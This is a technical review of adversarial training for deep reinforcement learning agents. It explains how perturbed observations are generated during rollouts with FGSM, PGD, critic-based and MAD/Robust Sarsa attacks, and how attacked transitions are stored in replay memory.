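# Adversarial training for deep reinforcement learning: learning from perturbed observations

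## Background: reinforcement learning agents and perturbed observations

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, with a numerical reward as the only feedback. Researchers have used it for video games, simulated robots and automated driving. Like image classifiers, these networks can change their output in response to an input change too small for a person to notice, which can lead the agent to take a wrong action.

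Adversarial training is a defence against this weakness. In its basic form, perturbed-rollout training, the developer attacks the agent while it is learning by altering its inputs during rollouts, the runs in its environment that yield the experience it learns from. The learning algorithm is otherwise unchanged. The idea came from image classification, and applying it to agents proved harder than it looks.

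### The agent and its task

The Atari game Pong is a simple example. Two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth, and a player who misses it loses a point. The agent is the program that moves one paddle. The environment is everything else, which here is the emulator that runs the game, including the opponent. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for Pong is the contents of the emulator's memory. The agent has no access to the state, but receives an observation (a picture of the screen). It then picks an action, such as up or down, and gets a reward of +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, and 0 on the great majority of steps. An episode is one complete game, played to 21 points, so its total reward is between −21 and +21.

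What counts is reward over the whole game. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return from time step t to the end of the game at step T as

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won immediately.

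A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the ball is heading for the bottom corner and the paddle is in the middle. The Q-value of "down" might be 0.7 and that of "up" −0.8, because going up now probably means missing the ball. An agent that knew all the Q-values would only have to pick the largest one each time. They obey a useful identity, the Bellman equation:

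$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′.

### How DQN learns

Mnih and colleagues trained a neural network, called a deep Q-network or DQN, to estimate Q-values directly from pixels. A single Pong frame shows the ball's position but not its direction, so the network takes the last four frames together. Each frame is first shrunk to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, so the four frames contain 28,224 numbers. Papers in this field usually treat the unperturbed stack of frames as if it were the true state and write s for both. The network has one output for each possible action, which estimates that action's Q-value. During a rollout the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except on some share of steps, when it acts at random to explore.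 In the 2013 experiments this share fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.

After every step the program stores a transition (s, a, r, s′), that is, what the agent saw, what it did, what reward it got and what it saw next. The store is the replay memory, and in 2013 it held the most recent million frames. To learn, the program draws a random batch of 32 transitions and computes for each a temporal-difference target

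$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

or simply y = r if the game ended there. It then adjusts the network's weights θ by a gradient step that shrinks the squared gap between y and the current estimate Q(s, a; θ). The name reflects that the target compares estimates from two successive moments: what the network predicted before the step, and what it predicts after seeing one more reward.

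The target y depends on a Q-network's own estimates, so if the network being trained also computed y, each update would shift the target it is trained to match. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) explains that the 2015 version of DQN therefore computes y with a second copy, the target network. Its weights θ⁻ are reset to the current values of θ after every set number of updates and stay fixed in between.

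Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order gets thousands of examples of one situation and then thousands of another. Replay memory breaks up these runs by drawing stored transitions at random, which also lets each transition be used in many updates. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that performance deteriorated severely without replay memory. DQN with replay memory beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games and reached over 75% of a professional human tester's level on more than half of the 49. In adversarial training, a perturbed frame that enters replay memory can turn up in training batches long after the attack that produced it.

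### Policy gradients, PPO and DDPG

Policy-gradient methods skip the Q-values and adjust the policy itself. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The usual estimate of the direction in which to move the weights is the average over a batch of

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t$$

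where the advantage Â is an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average. The average is only valid for actions that the current policy chose, so the plain method makes one update per batch and then needs fresh rollouts. It does not reuse old data.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns more from each batch of data by making several passes over it. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) make this safe by tracking the ratio between an action's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data, and removing any gain from pushing this ratio outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. PPO then discards the batch and keeps no replay memory. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with the 0.8 to 1.2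 band and −0.39 without any limit.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous actions, such as the force at a robot's joint. DQN cannot handle these because it would need an output for each of infinitely many actions. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, use two networks: an actor μ that maps the observation to an action, and a critic that estimates the Q-value of that action. The critic learns much as DQN does, with the target r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)), and the actor adjusts its weights to raise the critic's estimate. Like DQN, DDPG reuses old data heavily by drawing its batches from replay memory. It also has target networks, whose weights move slightly towards the current weights at every update. They move 0.5% of the way per update in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026),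 which applies DDPG to a simulated underwater vehicle that follows pipelines.

### Perturbations and the threat model

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a network's input that an attacker chooses to make the output wrong. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found such perturbations an order of magnitude more effective against deep reinforcement learning policies than random noise. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input value. Pixel brightness takes whole-number values from 0 to 255, which programs commonly rescale to the range 0 to 1. On the rescaled range, a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by at most one brightness step.

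Even a tiny change to each input can have a large effect on a DQN's output, because the attacker may shift all 28,224 inputs at once, each in the direction that does the most harm, and the effects add up. If the network were a linear function with weights w and each input could change by at most ε, the worst perturbation would change the output by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Real networks are not linear, but over short distances they are often close enough to linear for the argument to hold.

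Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put the situation in formal terms. The adversary is a function ν that takes the true state s and returns some other state ŝ, which must lie in a set B(s) of permitted substitutes. One time step then goes as follows:

$$\hat{s}_t = \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

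where p gives the probabilities of the possible next states. With a budget on pixels, B(s) contains every stack of frames in which no value differs from s by more than ε. The agent acts on ŝ, while the environment moves on from s. Whatever the attacker does to the picture, the ball in Pong stays where it is, and the game changes only through the paddle movement that the agent chooses after seeing the wrong picture. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS reading and drives into a wall; the wall was never anywhere else. This separates the problem from work in which the adversary changes the environment itself, for instance a robot's mass or the friction of the floor.

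The rewards also remain accurate. Behzadan and Munir state this explicitly for their attacker, who can change a game's pixels but not its score. An agent trained under attack therefore still receives the correct rewards for its actions, which makes it possible to learn from perturbed rollouts.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. This assumption fits most attacks on a trained agent, because the network's weights are fixed and the same frame always leads to the same perturbation. During training, the assumption no longer holds, because the weights keep changing and the perturbation for a given frame changes with them.

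A robust agent is then one that does well against the worst permitted adversary. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey, write the aim as a problem with two opposed parts, here in the notation used above:

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The policy that performs best against an adversary can be very different from the one that performs best when observations are unperturbed. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which an adversary makes the ordinarily optimal policy earn no reward by always showing the agent a state that leads it to choose the wrong action. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward because it ignores its observations.

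Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, showed that perturbed observations are a practical danger. They trained agents to play Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command, using DQN and two policy-gradient algorithms, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) and A3C. They then attacked the trained agents with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient computation. Natural reward is the average episode reward without an attack, and attack reward is the average under a stated attack and budget. In many cases, the attack reward at a budget of 0.001 was half the natural reward or less. DQN agents were generally the easiest to disrupt.

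A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, so this attack works on the numbers that enter the network, and saving the frame as an ordinary 8-bit image first would erase it. In other respects the results probably understate the problem. Huang and colleagues chose FGSM for its speed, even though it succeeds somewhat less often than attacks that need more computation. Perturbations computed on a different agent for the same game still did considerable damage in most games, though less than ones computed on the target itself, so keeping the network secret did not help much. When Huang and colleagues limited the total change to the image instead of the change per pixel, the best perturbation for one Pong frame was a fake ball, lower than the real one.

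### Adversarial training, from classifiers to agents

Huang and colleagues ended by proposing that developers add perturbed examples to training, as others had already done for image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat that defence as a problem of robust optimisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

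x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The inner part searches for the permitted perturbation that most harms the current network, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch, it attacks every image, then takes a gradient step on the attacked versions with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues report that networks trained this way resist a wide range of attacks significantly better.

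The procedure depends on the label. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a tiny perturbation, so the developer always knows the right answer for the attacked image. Pong has no list of right moves. The agent learns from a score, which may respond to a move only much later, and from targets that the algorithm computes from its own estimates. To attack a policy, Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the label with the action that the agent already preferred, and they acknowledge that this assumes the agent plays well. The assumption is reasonable for a fully trained agent, but an agent's preferences early in training are close to arbitrary, so an attack that steers it away from them may do no harm or may even help.

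The training data also differ, because a classifier's images are the same whatever the network does, while an agent collects its own data. Mnih and colleagues point out that if the agent's preferred action switches from left to right, the examples it trains on switch sides as well. Perturbing an observation can therefore change the agent's action and every observation that follows. An agent under heavy attack from the start might lose each rally so quickly that it rarely sees the long exchanges it needs to learn from.

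A mistake by a reinforcement learning agent can affect later steps, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next. A Pong agent that moves the wrong way in the middle of a rally may have time to recover, but the same move just before the ball arrives loses the point. Several slightly wrong moves in a row can also leave the paddle too far away to reach the ball, even if no single move looks serious. The harm an attack does is therefore the reward it takes away over the whole episode, and the loss at any single step is an unreliable guide to it. Finding the worst perturbation for one image involves searching only over that image's pixels, but finding the worst adversary for an agent also involves accounting for everything that might happen afterwards.

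Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results of applying adversarial training directly to reinforcement learning to such differences. In most of the environments they considered, simply adding perturbed observations to the replay memory either made training unstable and the agent worse, or did little to protect the agent from strong attacks.

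## How perturbed observations are generated during rollouts

A developer who trains an agent on perturbed observations has to produce them while the game is running. The attack intercepts each new frame from the environment and must find a perturbation for it before the agent can act. The choice of attack matters because an agent that trains against harmless perturbations gets little practice at resisting harmful ones.

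### One step of a perturbed rollout

For a DQN agent that plays Pong, an attacked time step goes like this:

1. The emulator produces a new frame, which completes the true observation s.
2. The program runs s through the current Q-network and notes the action with the highest Q-value, a*. This is what the agent would do if left alone.
3. The attack uses the network's weights to compute a perturbation δ, in which no value exceeds the budget ε, and forms the altered observation ŝ = s + δ.
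4. The agent runs ŝ through the same network and takes the action that now has the highest Q-value.
5. The emulator carries out that action in the real game and returns the reward and the next frame.

The program then stores the transition, and developers have to decide whether it should contain s or ŝ.

For the attack in step 3, Behzadan and Munir note that their attacker has to know the Q-network's weights at each moment, but not the reward function, the rules of the game or how the agent explores. A developer who attacks their own agent already has the weights, but training keeps changing them, so the developer has to compute each perturbation afresh. On exploration steps, the agent acts at random whatever it sees, so the perturbation doesn't affect the game.

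### Random noise, FGSM and PGD

The simplest perturbation is uniform random noise, which ignores the network altogether. The program draws a separate number for each input value i:

$$\delta_i \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

Kos and Song tested a variant on Pong that drew noise values from 0 to β, so it could only brighten the picture. Noise with β up to 0.02, about five brightness steps, hardly affected the agent, but at 0.05 the agent played far worse.

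FGSM uses the network's gradient to choose a direction for each pixel. The loss it increases is the cross-entropy between the network's output and a label, for which the agent's preferred action a* stands in. A DQN outputs Q-values instead of probabilities, so the attack first converts them with the softmax function, a step that the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes in its account of the attack by Huang and colleagues:

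$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad J(s, a^*) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$$

The loss J is small when the network strongly prefers a*. FGSM computes the gradient of J with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases J:

$$\hat{s} = s + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s, a^*)\big)$$

FGSM needs only one gradient. Huang and colleagues explain that it treats the loss as linear in the pixels, and its formula is the exact solution under that approximation.

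Suppose an agent has only two actions, with Q-values of 0.70 for "down" and 0.68 for "up", a margin of 0.02. Suppose also that the absolute values of the margin's gradient sum to 6 across all 28,224 inputs. That averages about 0.0002 per input, so no single pixel matters much. FGSM with a budget of 1/255 moves every pixel in the direction that shrinks the margin, reducing it by 6/255, or about 0.0235. The margin falls to about −0.0035, and the paddle goes up instead of down. A budget of about 0.0033 would have been just enough to change the action.

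Uniform noise with the same budget would almost certainly not change the decision, because about half the pixels would move in a direction that widens the margin and the effects would mostly cancel. If the gradient is spread evenly over the inputs, the typical change in the margin is about 0.00008, nearly 300 times smaller than with FGSM.

The calculation assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole step, which is only roughly true of a real network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore splits the step into K smaller ones and recomputes the gradient each time. Zhang and colleagues use this form against DQN:

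$$s^{0} = s, \qquad s^{k+1} = s^{k} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{s^k} J(s^{k}, a^*)\big), \qquad \hat{s} = s^{K}$$

For all K steps, a* is the action that the agent preferred on the true frame. With K = 1 the method is FGSM. With K = 10 and a budget of 1/255, each step changes a pixel by a tenth of a brightness level, so the total can't exceed the budget. Versions with larger steps have to clip the result back into the permitted range, which is the projection in projected gradient descent (PGD). If the gradient at a pixel changes sign partway through, PGD reverses direction there, whereas FGSM makes the whole change in the direction set by the first gradient.

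Researchers still use these attacks as standard tests. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) evaluates grid-navigation policies under FGSM, PGD and Gaussian noise, among others. In one episode with FGSM at a budget of 0.20, an ordinary PPO policy moved erratically and reached one of four goals, while an adversarially trained one reached all four from the same starting position.

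### Aiming at the worst action

FGSM and PGD, as described so far, count as successful if the agent takes any action other than a*, even one that is almost as good. If the Q-values are 0.70 for "down", 0.66 for "stay" and −0.80 for "up", an attack that produces "stay" lowers the agent's estimated return by only 0.04, while one that produces "up" lowers it by 1.50.

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, therefore aim at the action with the lowest Q-value, a_w. Their loss is

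$$J_w(s) = -\log \pi(a_w \mid s)$$

where π is again the softmax of the Q-values. The attack lowers this loss, which is the same as raising the probability of the worst action. They point out that reducing the probability of the best action, as the attack by Huang and colleagues does, need not have this effect, since the probability may go to some other action that is nearly as good.

The attack computes the gradient of J_w once, from the target network, and scales it to length one. It then draws random distances and moves the observation against the gradient by each distance to produce a set of candidates. For each candidate, it finds the action the current Q-network would choose and uses the target network to evaluate that action at the true state s. It keeps the candidate whose action has the lowest value. The budget limits the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change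 to each input.

The check is useful because a lower loss doesn't guarantee a different action. A perturbation might raise the probability of the worst action from 0.1 to 0.3 without changing the agent's choice. Trying several distances also helps, because a longer step can pass through a region where the agent makes a mistake and end beyond it. Kos and Song plotted the action that a Pong agent chose across a plane of slightly altered versions of one frame, and found that the actions formed many small, irregular regions.

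Pattanaik and colleagues tested the attack on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The attack reduced the agents' reward more than FGSM did. A cruder attack that drew random noise many times and applied the same check also beat FGSM, although it used no gradient. In the pole task, the agent can only push left or right, so the worst action is the one it didn't prefer. In this task, the attack's advantage over FGSM can't come from the choice of target and probably comes from the search and the check.

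Both the loss and the check rely on the agent's own Q-values, which Pattanaik and colleagues assume are close to optimal. The target network is a slightly older copy of the network under attack, so it may well have the same errors. If the Q-values wrongly rank an excellent action lowest, the attack will help the agent by steering it toward that action.

### The critic attack and its correction

When actions are continuous, an attack can't go through them all to find the worst one. Against DDPG, Pattanaik and colleagues instead use the critic's gradient to look for an observation that lowers its estimate of the action's value. Because the observation enters the critic directly and also through the actor μ, the gradient has two parts:

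$$\nabla_s Q(s, \mu(s)) = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial \mu}\,\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial s}$$

Zhang and colleagues identified a mistake here. The term ∂Q/∂s measures how the value would fall if the robot were really in a different state, but an attack on observations leaves the robot where it is. Suppose the attack alters the sensor readings of a walking robot until they resemble a fall. The critic's estimate drops sharply, yet the action that the agent picks in response may do no harm to a robot that is still upright. The corrected attack keeps the true state s⁰ as the critic's first input and lets the perturbation act only through the agent's choice:

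$$s^{k+1} = s^{k} - \eta\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{s^k} Q(s^{0}, \mu(s^{k}))\big)$$

where η is the step size. Zhang and colleagues found this form more successful. The original attack was not completely misdirected, because its final check did evaluate each action at the true state. The error affected the line along which it looked for candidates.

Recent work still uses the critic in this way. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks soft actor-critic agents by passing gradients from the critic back through the actor to the observation. Soft actor-critic is a relative of DDPG whose actor outputs a probability distribution over actions. The critic trains on unperturbed observations, while the actor receives perturbed ones. This makes sense because an action's value depends on the robot's actual state.

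An attacker has less information to use against PPO, which learns only a policy and V(s), an estimate of the return from state s. Because V doesn't take an action as input, the attacker can't use it to estimate the value of a particular action in the true state. The nearest substitute is to search for an observation with a low V(ŝ), which Zhang and colleagues did both to attack PPO agents and to train their adversarial PPO baselines. This repeats the mistake in the original critic attack, and PPO has no Q-value with which to correct it. In Pong, the search finds an image in which the agent appears to be about to lose the point, but the agent's response to that image may be good in the real rally.

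### Attacks that do not need the agent's critic

An attack that relies on the agent's critic can also fail because the critic's estimates are wrong or its gradients are uninformative. The attack then has no useful direction in which to perturb the observation, and an agent may look robust for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that don't rely on the agent's critic.

The maximal-action-difference attack (MAD) looks for the permitted observation that changes the agent's action the most. PPO for robots usually draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(s) and a covariance matrix Σ that doesn't depend on the state. For such a policy, the attack solves

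$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\hat{s})\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\hat{s})\big)$$

This is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the action distributions with and without the attack. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to components of the action in which the policy normally varies little. DDPG has no action distribution, so the attack omits Σ.

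Plain gradient steps starting at ŝ = s would not change the observation, because the difference is zero there, its lowest possible value, and so the gradient is also zero. The attack therefore adds random noise to each gradient step, a method known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and brings the result back within the budget. MAD needs only the policy, so a developer could use it during training with any of these algorithms. However, it does not use reward, and the largest change in a robot's movement is not always the most damaging one.

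Robust Sarsa (RS) does take account of reward, by training a new critic for the attacker. The attacker freezes the agent's policy, lets it act, and records what happens. From these rollouts it trains a network Q to minimise

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum is the ordinary temporal-difference error, except that a′ is the action the policy took next, not the best one available. This is the Sarsa rule, and it gives the value of actions under the current policy. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalises the critic if its estimate changes a lot when the action changes slightly, for instance by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this penalty, the critic's gradient may lead to actions that seem bad only because of some irregularity in the network. The attacker then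 runs the corrected critic attack with the new critic in place of the agent's own.

The penalty often makes a large difference. Adding it to the attacker's critic training reduced the attack reward against an ordinary PPO agent from 2,757 to 779 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and from 2,225 to 914 on the two-legged Walker2d. On Humanoid, a robot with 376 input values, the attack reward increased from 716 to 1,036.

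The table gives the average reward over 50 episodes for the same three ordinary PPO agents. The budget applies to normalised sensor readings. RS+MAD minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Low V(ŝ) | MAD | RS | RS+MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
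| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

On Walker2d and Humanoid, the attack through V did no more harm than random noise. The adversarial PPO baselines were trained against this same attack, so their results are weak evidence of what PPO could learn from a stronger attack. The MAD attack did serious damage on Humanoid but almost none on Walker2d, where the RS attack removed about 80% of the reward.

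RS is not always the strongest attack. On the four-legged Ant task, MAD reduced an ordinary DDPG agent's reward from 1,487 to 180, while RS reduced it only to 336. When the agent had to balance an inverted pendulum, RS reduced its reward from a perfect 1,000 to 92, while the other attacks, including the hybrid, had no effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its lowest reward across all five attacks.

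RS is awkward to use during training because the attacker's critic is fitted to one fixed policy. The critic goes out of date as soon as the agent's policy changes, so a developer would have to keep retraining it alongside the agent.

### When to attack

The developer also has to decide when in training the attacks should begin. Behzadan and Munir started theirs once the agent's average reward had roughly levelled off. Kos and Song trained their Pong agent normally before exposing it to perturbations, and Pattanaik and colleagues took an already trained agent and trained it under attack for as long as it had first been trained. By then the agent's preferences are reliable enough to serve as labels. Starting late also avoids wasted effort, because a DQN agent that begins with purely random actions ignores its observations at first, so perturbing them can't change how it plays.

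Attacks need not perturb every frame once they have begun. Behzadan and Munir perturbed each observation with probability p, the attack share, and compared values of p from 0.2 to 1. At p = 0.2, the agent sees on average four unperturbed frames for every perturbed one, which often gives it time to undo a wrong move.

Kos and Song studied timing more closely by attacking a trained Pong agent with FGSM. The agent was trained with A3C, which learns a value function V as PPO does. (The attack budget is 0.001 in their text but 0.005 in their figure labels.) The attack was not very effective when they perturbed only every tenth frame. When they also added each perturbation to the following nine frames, the attack worked as well as when they computed a new perturbation for every frame, presumably because consecutive Pong frames differ so little.

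A third version perturbed a frame only if V, computed on the true frame, was above 1.4, in order to disturb the agent just when it was about to win a point. It used about 120 perturbations per episode and did far more damage than the version that perturbed every tenth frame, which used 125. The number of perturbed frames is therefore a poor measure of how damaging an attack is. Two training runs that perturb the same share of frames could give an agent very different experience, depending on whether the perturbations arrive at critical moments or while the ball is far away.

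Attacking every frame isn't necessarily the most harmful strategy. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) construct a small grid in which one square gives a reward of +1, another gives −1, and reaching either ends the episode. The best and worst routes both pass through the same square and leave it by moving right. An attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action will divert it from this shared path and so keep it from reaching the −1. The attacker would do more harm by leaving the agent's observation unperturbed at that square.

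Being able to skip steps doesn't entirely solve the problem. In a second grid, the attacker can only leave the agent alone or push it to one particular alternative, and neither leads to the −1. The attacker needs to be able to choose the agent's action, and to choose well it needs to know where each action leads. The worst-action attack chooses using the agent's Q-values, which are calculated as if the agent will play well from the next step onwards, but it won't if the attack continues. Learned adversaries account for this by training on the reward of whole episodes.

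### What the attacks cost

FGSM requires one gradient computation per attacked frame, and K-step PGD requires K. Zhang and colleagues trained their adversarial DQN baseline for 6 million frames and attacked half of them. If the agent makes one decision per frame, attacking those 3 million frames would take 30 million extra gradient computations with 10-step PGD, or 3 million with FGSM.

In their version of DQN, the agent also makes one learning update after every step, on a batch of 32 transitions. This adds up to 192 million transitions over 6 million steps, so the attack increases the number of frames that go through the network by only about 16%. The delay is probably greater, because a graphics card can process the 32 transitions of a batch at the same time, but the ten steps of PGD have to run one after another while the game is paused. The number of consecutive computations rises from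 6 million to 36 million. Running several copies of the game at once and attacking their frames together would recover some of the lost time.

Zhang and colleagues' training times give some idea of how much such searches slow training. Ordinary DQN took about 15 hours on one graphics card. A version with a robustness penalty, which runs a gradient search on the training batches instead of on the frames during play, took about 40 hours. The relative slowdown is smaller for robots. Zhang and colleagues found that with PPO and DDPG, a 10-step search slowed training by much less than a factor of ten, because in many environments the physics simulation takes most of the time and the policy networks are small.

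The attack by Pattanaik and colleagues uses one gradient per step but then tests many candidate observations. They drew 200 samples per step, which comes to 200 million candidates over the million steps of training on Hopper. Each candidate has to pass through the actor and then the critic. The candidates don't depend on one another, so the program can evaluate all 200 together, which it can't do with the steps of PGD.

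## What is stored in replay memory, and how much of it is perturbed

When an attack alters an observation, the program has two versions of it, the true observation s and the altered observation ŝ, which the agent acted on. If the attack also alters the next observation, there are two versions of that as well, s′ and ŝ′. The action a and the reward r are the same whichever version the program stores. A developer who adds attacks to DQN or DDPG has to choose which observations go into replay memory, and that choice determines which inputs the network trains on.

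### Four ways to record an attacked step

| Stored transition | What the network learns from it |
|---|---|
| (ŝ, a, r, s′) | The value of the action that the attack caused, given the perturbed observation |
| (s, a, r, s′) | The value of the same action, given the true observation |
| (s, a, r, ŝ′) | The value of an action, using a target computed from a perturbed observation |
| Both (s, a, r, s′) and (ŝ, a, r, s′) | The same value for both versions of the observation |

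The earlier Pong agent has Q-values of 0.70 for "down" and 0.68 for "up" on the true frame. The attack makes it choose "up", and it misses the ball. If the program stores the perturbed frame ŝ, training lowers the Q-value of "up" for that frame, so the agent becomes more likely to choose "down" when it sees a similar perturbed frame. Perturbed-rollout training is meant to teach the agent this, and the agent learns the right action because the rewards remain accurate.

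If the program stores the true frame s instead, training lowers the Q-value of "up" for that frame. DQN can learn from such a transition because the Q-value of an action doesn't depend on why the agent took it. But the network never trains on a perturbed input, so the attack becomes exploration that favours bad actions. The agent learns what follows a mistake and how to recover from it.

This can still protect the agent indirectly. If the correct value of "up" is −0.80, the margin on the true frame grows from 0.02 to 1.50, and an attack that shifts the margin by 0.0235 no longer changes the action. But the margin grows only where the network had overestimated the bad action's value. In the middle of a rally, a single wrong move often has almost no effect on the outcome, so the correct margin is small, and training on true frames does not make the network less sensitive to small changes in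 the pixels.

A true observation is usually followed by a perturbed one in a stored transition because only some steps are attacked. If the program stores whatever the agent saw, and each step is attacked independently with probability p, then at p = 0.2 about 64% of transitions contain two true observations and 4% contain two perturbed ones. The rest are split evenly, with 16% going from true to perturbed and 16% from perturbed to true. At p = 0.4, only 36% of transitions contain two true observations.

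Storing both the true and the perturbed version of the current observation comes closest to adversarial training for classifiers, because the perturbed frame gets the same target as the true one, just as an attacked image keeps its original label. This takes more memory and requires access to the true frame, which a developer has but the victim of an outside attacker does not. Programs often store Atari pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, using one byte each, but the attack produces fractional values. Ten-step PGD might leave a pixel at 120.4, which the program must either round or store in a format that takes up to four times the space.

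In DDPG, the choice of which observations to store in replay memory affects both the actor and the critic. If the memory contains only true observations, the actor never trains on perturbed sensor readings. If it contains only perturbed ones, the critic has to estimate the value of an action from readings that don't match the robot's actual position.

### Which version the papers used

Behzadan and Munir assume an attacker who sits between the game and the agent and alters each frame before the agent observes it. The agent has only altered frames to store, so its replay memory must contain perturbed observations. Their explanation of how agents recover from an attack also depends on this, since they suggest that the memory needs enough perturbed experience for random batches to represent the perturbations properly. However, they don't write out the stored transition, and the documentation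 for their released code, *rl-attack*, describes an option for setting the attack probability but not what the memory contains. Kos and Song use A3C, which has no replay memory.

Zhang and colleagues give "putting adversarial states into the replay buffer" as their example of naive adversarial training, but their released code stores unperturbed observations instead. In *train.py*, which trains their DQN agents, the program copies the current observation and attacks the copy on a share of steps that the developer sets. The agent acts on the attacked copy, and the program then stores the original observation, the action, the reward and the unperturbed next observation. In this mode the learning update doesn't attack the stored observations either, so the loss is computed only on unperturbed frames.

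If this code produced the adversarially trained DQN in Zhang and colleagues' paper, that agent explored bad actions but never trained on perturbed frames. The paper labels the baseline with a citation to Behzadan and Munir, whose agents probably did train on such frames. The baseline's results would then be weak evidence about Behzadan and Munir's method.

It is unclear what Pattanaik and colleagues stored in replay memory. Their pseudocode computes an altered observation, chooses an action from it, and takes that action in the true state. The next line updates the weights with the ordinary rule for DQN (they use a variant called double DQN) or DDPG, and no line adds anything to replay memory. Xu and colleagues write in their survey that the method stores the perturbed states, but the pseudocode doesn't confirm this.

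Other descriptions by the same team emphasise the actions. In a shorter conference version of the paper, Pattanaik and colleagues write that the adversary fools the agent into sampling the worst trajectories directly. A poster by Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues, *Harnessing Adversarial Attacks to Improve Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a corrupted state that forces the agent to take a bad action. This emphasis would fit a memory that stored true states, but the trajectories would be just as bad if it stored perturbed ones. The team built on two existing libraries, keras-rl and rllab, and what ended up in memory depends on where in the training loop they inserted the attack. They tested the agents under changed physics, such as a different cart mass. The results don't help settle the question, because practice at recovering from bad actions could improve them without any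 training on perturbed inputs.

### Outdated perturbations

When a program stores a perturbed observation, the perturbation was computed for the network's weights at that moment, and those weights will have changed by the time the program trains on it. Adversarial training for classifiers avoids this problem by attacking every batch with the current weights. If a replay memory holds 50,000 transitions and the program samples them uniformly, the average transition in a batch is 25,000 steps old. With a million transitions, the average is 500,000 steps.

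An FGSM perturbation works because its sign matches the sign of the gradient at every pixel, but some of the gradient's signs reverse as the network changes. Suppose the gradient has the same magnitude at every pixel. If its sign has reversed at 10% of them, a stored perturbation shifts the output 80% as much as a new one would. At 25% it has half the effect, and at 50% it does no more than random noise. An agent could then be training on many frames that no longer fool it, while new attacks still work.

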